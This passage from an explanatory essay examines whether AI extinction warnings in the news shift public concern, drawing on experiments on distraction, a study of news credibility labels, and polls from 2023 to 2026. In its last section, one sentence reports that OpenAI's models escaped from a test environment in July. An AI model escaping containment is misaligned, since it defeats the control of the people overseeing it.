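The first study asked 3,000 Americans how likely they thought AI was to cause each outcome, or to be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this "capability" question might mix up how probable an outcome is with how much it would matter, so the second study asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons to rate these separately: how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The third study asked 4,800 Americans all three questions.

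| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
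| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual threshold of 0.05, three or four would look significant even if all 69 were false. The adjusted P values correct for this.

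Extinction headlines raised belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Six of the seven effects on views of immediate risks were also positive, though most of those six were too small to distinguish from zero. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate risks, these effects should have been negative.

The one negative result came from the second study, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, with an adjusted P value just above the threshold. A plausible explanation is that a biased loan decision may seem minor after five headlines about the end of the world. But the larger third study did not reproduce the drop. Its published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which is hard to reconcile with a fall as large as 0.42. Half the participants in the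 second study were British, and each participant rated one statement of each kind instead of all of them, which might explain the difference. A small drop is still possible.

Participants in the third study thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. Yet they rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd because few harms could be worse than human extinction. Some participants may have rated the impact of existential harms lower because they doubted those harms would happen.

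### How much of the distraction charge survives

Some readers have taken the experiments as a complete refutation of the distraction claim. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that the claim "simply is not true". In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes said only that talk of distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to current ones, which is closer to what the experiments can support.

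These results are good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that fear of extinction reduces their concern about deepfakes. But participants in the extinction group didn't miss any other news by reading those headlines. On a real front page, a story about superintelligence may replace one about a wrongful arrest based on facial recognition, and readers who never hear about the arrest can't worry about it.

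Participants could also give every risk a high score, while a legislator who can schedule only one hearing has to choose among them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as humanlike, makes a similar point. It accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against the claim that extinction stories distract individuals, but leaves open how these stories affect funding, regulators' attention and the choice of experts. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

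Critics who make this institutional version of the charge still have to show cause and effect. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes one form of it, in which talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. The paper objects that ChatGPT's success could explain both trends, because it attracted investors and made more people worry about where AI was heading. It concedes that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract from present harms. Even then, critics would need to show that talk of extinction gave those executives their influence.

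Another gap in the research is the effect of repeated exposure. Five headlines in one survey are very different from the weeks of coverage that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation. Repetition might strengthen the effect, or people might get used to the warnings and stop noticing them.

By contrast, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see no link between extinction and their own lives. They argue that concern about AI rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health, and report that a test of messages on 1,063 people supported this. The team, which includes members of the Seismic Foundation and Blue State, aimed to find out what mobilises people. The result is more useful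 to campaigns than to newsrooms, because a message can mobilise people without being the most accurate account of the risk.

### Credibility labels in the browser

Services such as NewsGuard hope that people who see a rating will choose better sources. Aslett, Guess and colleagues tested this in *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, published in 2022. They used NewsGuard's browser extension, which put a green shield beside links to sites NewsGuard rated reliable and a red shield beside links to those it rated unreliable. At the time, Fox News had a green shield and the left-wing site Daily Kos a red one.

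The researchers surveyed 3,337 Americans twice in May and June 2020. They asked whether participants were willing to install an extension, then offered a randomly chosen group an incentive to install NewsGuard. They also had browsing records for 968 participants, so they could check which sites these people visited without relying on their memories.

They then compared everyone who was offered the extension with everyone who wasn't, whether or not they had installed it. This keeps differences between keen and reluctant users from skewing the results, but it shrinks the measured effect if many people refuse. The paper's figures for how many people installed the extension are hard to reconcile. In one place, 95% of the group passed the first check that the extension was working and 80% passed both checks. In another, only 57% of those who finished the study had installed it.

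The conclusion is much the same either way. The labels changed participants' browsing by less than 0.08 standard deviations on every measure, including the share of visits to unreliable sites. Even if only 57% had installed the extension, the effect on those who did would be below 0.08 / 0.57 = 0.14 standard deviations, still under the 0.2 that the researchers treat as negligible. Belief in false claims about Covid-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement changed by less than 0.03 standard deviations, and trust in the media by less than 0.05.

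One reason may be that most participants' news diets had little room to improve. More than 65% of the participants with browsing records had visited no unreliable site in the weeks before the experiment, and the news they read had an average NewsGuard score of 87.6. Many participants may also have rarely seen the shields, since the typical participant spent only a few seconds a day on Google's results pages.

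The labels seemed to help the tenth of participants with the worst news diets. The average score of their news rose by 5.4% while the labels were working and by 8.6% in the two weeks after the free version stopped working. For someone whose news averaged 70 points, the score would rise to about 74 and then 76. The larger gain later could mean people had learned which sites to avoid.

But this group contained only about 97 people, divided between those who got the offer and those who didn't. Aslett and colleagues had not planned the analysis and ran it after finding no average effect. They also looked at older people, Republicans and people with weak digital skills, and found no significant effect on the quality of the news these groups read. With enough subgroups, one may well show an effect by chance, so this result needs testing in a new experiment that recruits heavy readers of unreliable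 sites from the start.

Two organizations framed the study's results differently. NewsGuard (2022) announced that its ratings improve the news diets of the biggest consumers of false news. The Center for Social Media and Politics at New York University, where several of the researchers worked, announced "limited effects". Both releases described real results, but NewsGuard's headline omitted the main one.

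Popular Science's *The biggest consumers of fake news may benefit* describes an earlier experiment in which putting "false" labels on some articles made people trust the unlabelled ones more, including articles nobody had checked. Researchers call this the implied truth effect. The labels in that experiment were on articles rather than outlets, but readers could also mistake a missing outlet rating for approval.

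Aslett and colleagues did not ask about any claims concerning AI. A green shield would look the same beside a careful explanation of superintelligence as beside a careless one, so labels based on an article's own features, like those in SciLens, may be more useful.

### How worried people are depends on the question

The best-known recent figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, about three weeks after Coxon resigned. Quinnipiac asked Americans, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" In total, 73% were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%), and 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

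Other polls used different questions and produced different results. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) found that 27% of the 3,008 registered voters polled in May and June thought extinction from AI was likely.

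These results can all be true at once. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could be very concerned, call the risk moderate, and still say extinction is unlikely. Headline writers therefore shouldn't present the 73% as the share of Americans who expect AI to kill everyone.

Jain's headline also has a problem, because people can care about a danger and still rank their rent and health care above it. Only 6% of voters named AI among their two most important issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but left AI off that list. This gap between belief and priority is interesting mainly because agenda-setting research is about perceived importance. Even if the news has convinced those voters that AI will probably end humanity, it has not made them treat AI as a leading political issue.

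Two other Quinnipiac results are relevant to how people might read the coverage. More respondents worried about people using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about AI agents acting on their own (33%), although the September warnings were mostly about AI agents. And 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so reporters who rely on those leaders to explain the danger are quoting people most of the audience distrusts.

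Americans' general attitudes to AI also lean negative. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), published by the research site Our World in Data, compared surveys by Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, Annenberg and Ipsos and found more negative than positive views in all five. The size of the gap depends heavily on the answer options. In Pew's June survey, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited, and 37% said they felt both equally. Quinnipiac's March question offered only more good or more harm as answers, and 34% chose good.

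Roser used only surveys that recruit people at random and left out opt-in panels, which anyone can join and whose results can be misleading. In one opt-in poll, a fifth of Americans under 30 called the Holocaust a myth, but only 3% agreed when Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel. Hoes and Gilardi recruited their participants through an opt-in survey website. That matters less for an experiment, since random assignment makes the groups comparable, but the participants' ratings may not match those of the whole population.

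### Polls before and after September 2026

A fair comparison over time needs the same question and preferably the same pollster. Quinnipiac's question about daily life comes close. In March 2026, 55% of Americans expected AI to do them more harm than good, and in September 53% did. The two-point fall could easily be chance, and it gives no sign that the extinction warnings made people more negative about AI in their own lives. However, the question doesn't mention survival, and Quinnipiac gave no earlier figure to compare with the 73%.

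Much of the recent souring in public opinion of AI came before September. According to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), Quinnipiac's March figure was already 11 points higher than a year before. Semafor reported figures from Gallup and Bentley University showing that the share of people who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40% over the year to May 2026. In the Pew Research Center's longer series, the share who are more concerned than excited about AI jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and then hardly moved.

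YouGov has the longest series on extinction itself. It asks how concerned people are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov published the first result in April 2023, and YouGov (2023) repeated the question that November. MarketingProfs reported the figure for late 2024, and YouGov (2025) gives the last two in this table:

| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
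| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

These polls use an opt-in panel, so the changes between polls are more informative than the levels, but even the changes are uncertain. The June 2025 poll had a margin of error of about 4 points. If the March poll had the same margin, the margin for the difference would be √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points, just under the six-point rise.

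Quinnipiac's 73% is not comparable with the figures in this table, so it does not show a 30-point rise. "Could potentially threaten human survival" is much weaker than "will cause the end of the human race", so more people can be expected to worry about it. Small changes in wording also prevent direct comparison within the series. In March 2026, YouGov found 41% concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, a question that also covers nuclear weapons and engineered viruses.

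### Why a rise would not show that coverage caused it

Pollsters sometimes attribute growing concern about AI to news coverage. When the share of Britons who saw AI as a top threat to human survival rose by ten points in 2023, YouGov (2023) said this was "no surprise" given the headlines about extinction. The headlines may explain the rise, especially as it came suddenly after six years of polling. But ChatGPT had also just become popular, and people who had tried it might have grown worried without reading any warnings.

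The American figures from the same year point the other way. In May 2023, the heads of leading AI companies signed a widely reported statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Concern was 46% in April and 43% in November. The statement may have had no effect, or it may have caused a rise that faded by November or was offset by other events. Two polls seven months apart are not enough to determine which.

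Coverage does not easily explain differences between political groups either. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Allaham and colleagues found that right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk slightly more often than left-leaning ones up to October 2024. If mentions alone drove concern, conservatives should have become at least as worried as liberals.

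Party politics probably influences how people view AI risk. President Trump has championed the AI industry and called the fear of extinction a hoax in his posts, which might reassure his supporters and alarm his opponents. Shortly after those posts, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious.

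A rise in concern after September could have several other causes. OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment in July, data centers were an issue in the midterm campaign, and many people had new experiences of AI at work. Editors may also have been responding to worries readers already had.

Surveying the same people before and after a news story would help show whether following it raised their concern. Suppose concern rose from 40% to 50% among people who followed the story and from 38% to 46% among those who did not. Following the story might explain only two points of the first group's ten-point rise, because concern also rose eight points in the other group. Even those two points could have another cause, since people who follow AI news differ from people who avoid it.

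Separating the effect of reporters' framing from the effect of the warning itself is even harder. Almost any accurate report would have told readers that an Anthropic researcher feared AI could kill everyone, which may be alarming however it is framed. To isolate the effect of framing, researchers could randomly assign people to read different real reports of the same event, such as one that explains how a takeover might happen and one that treats the warning as marketing, and then question them again a month later.
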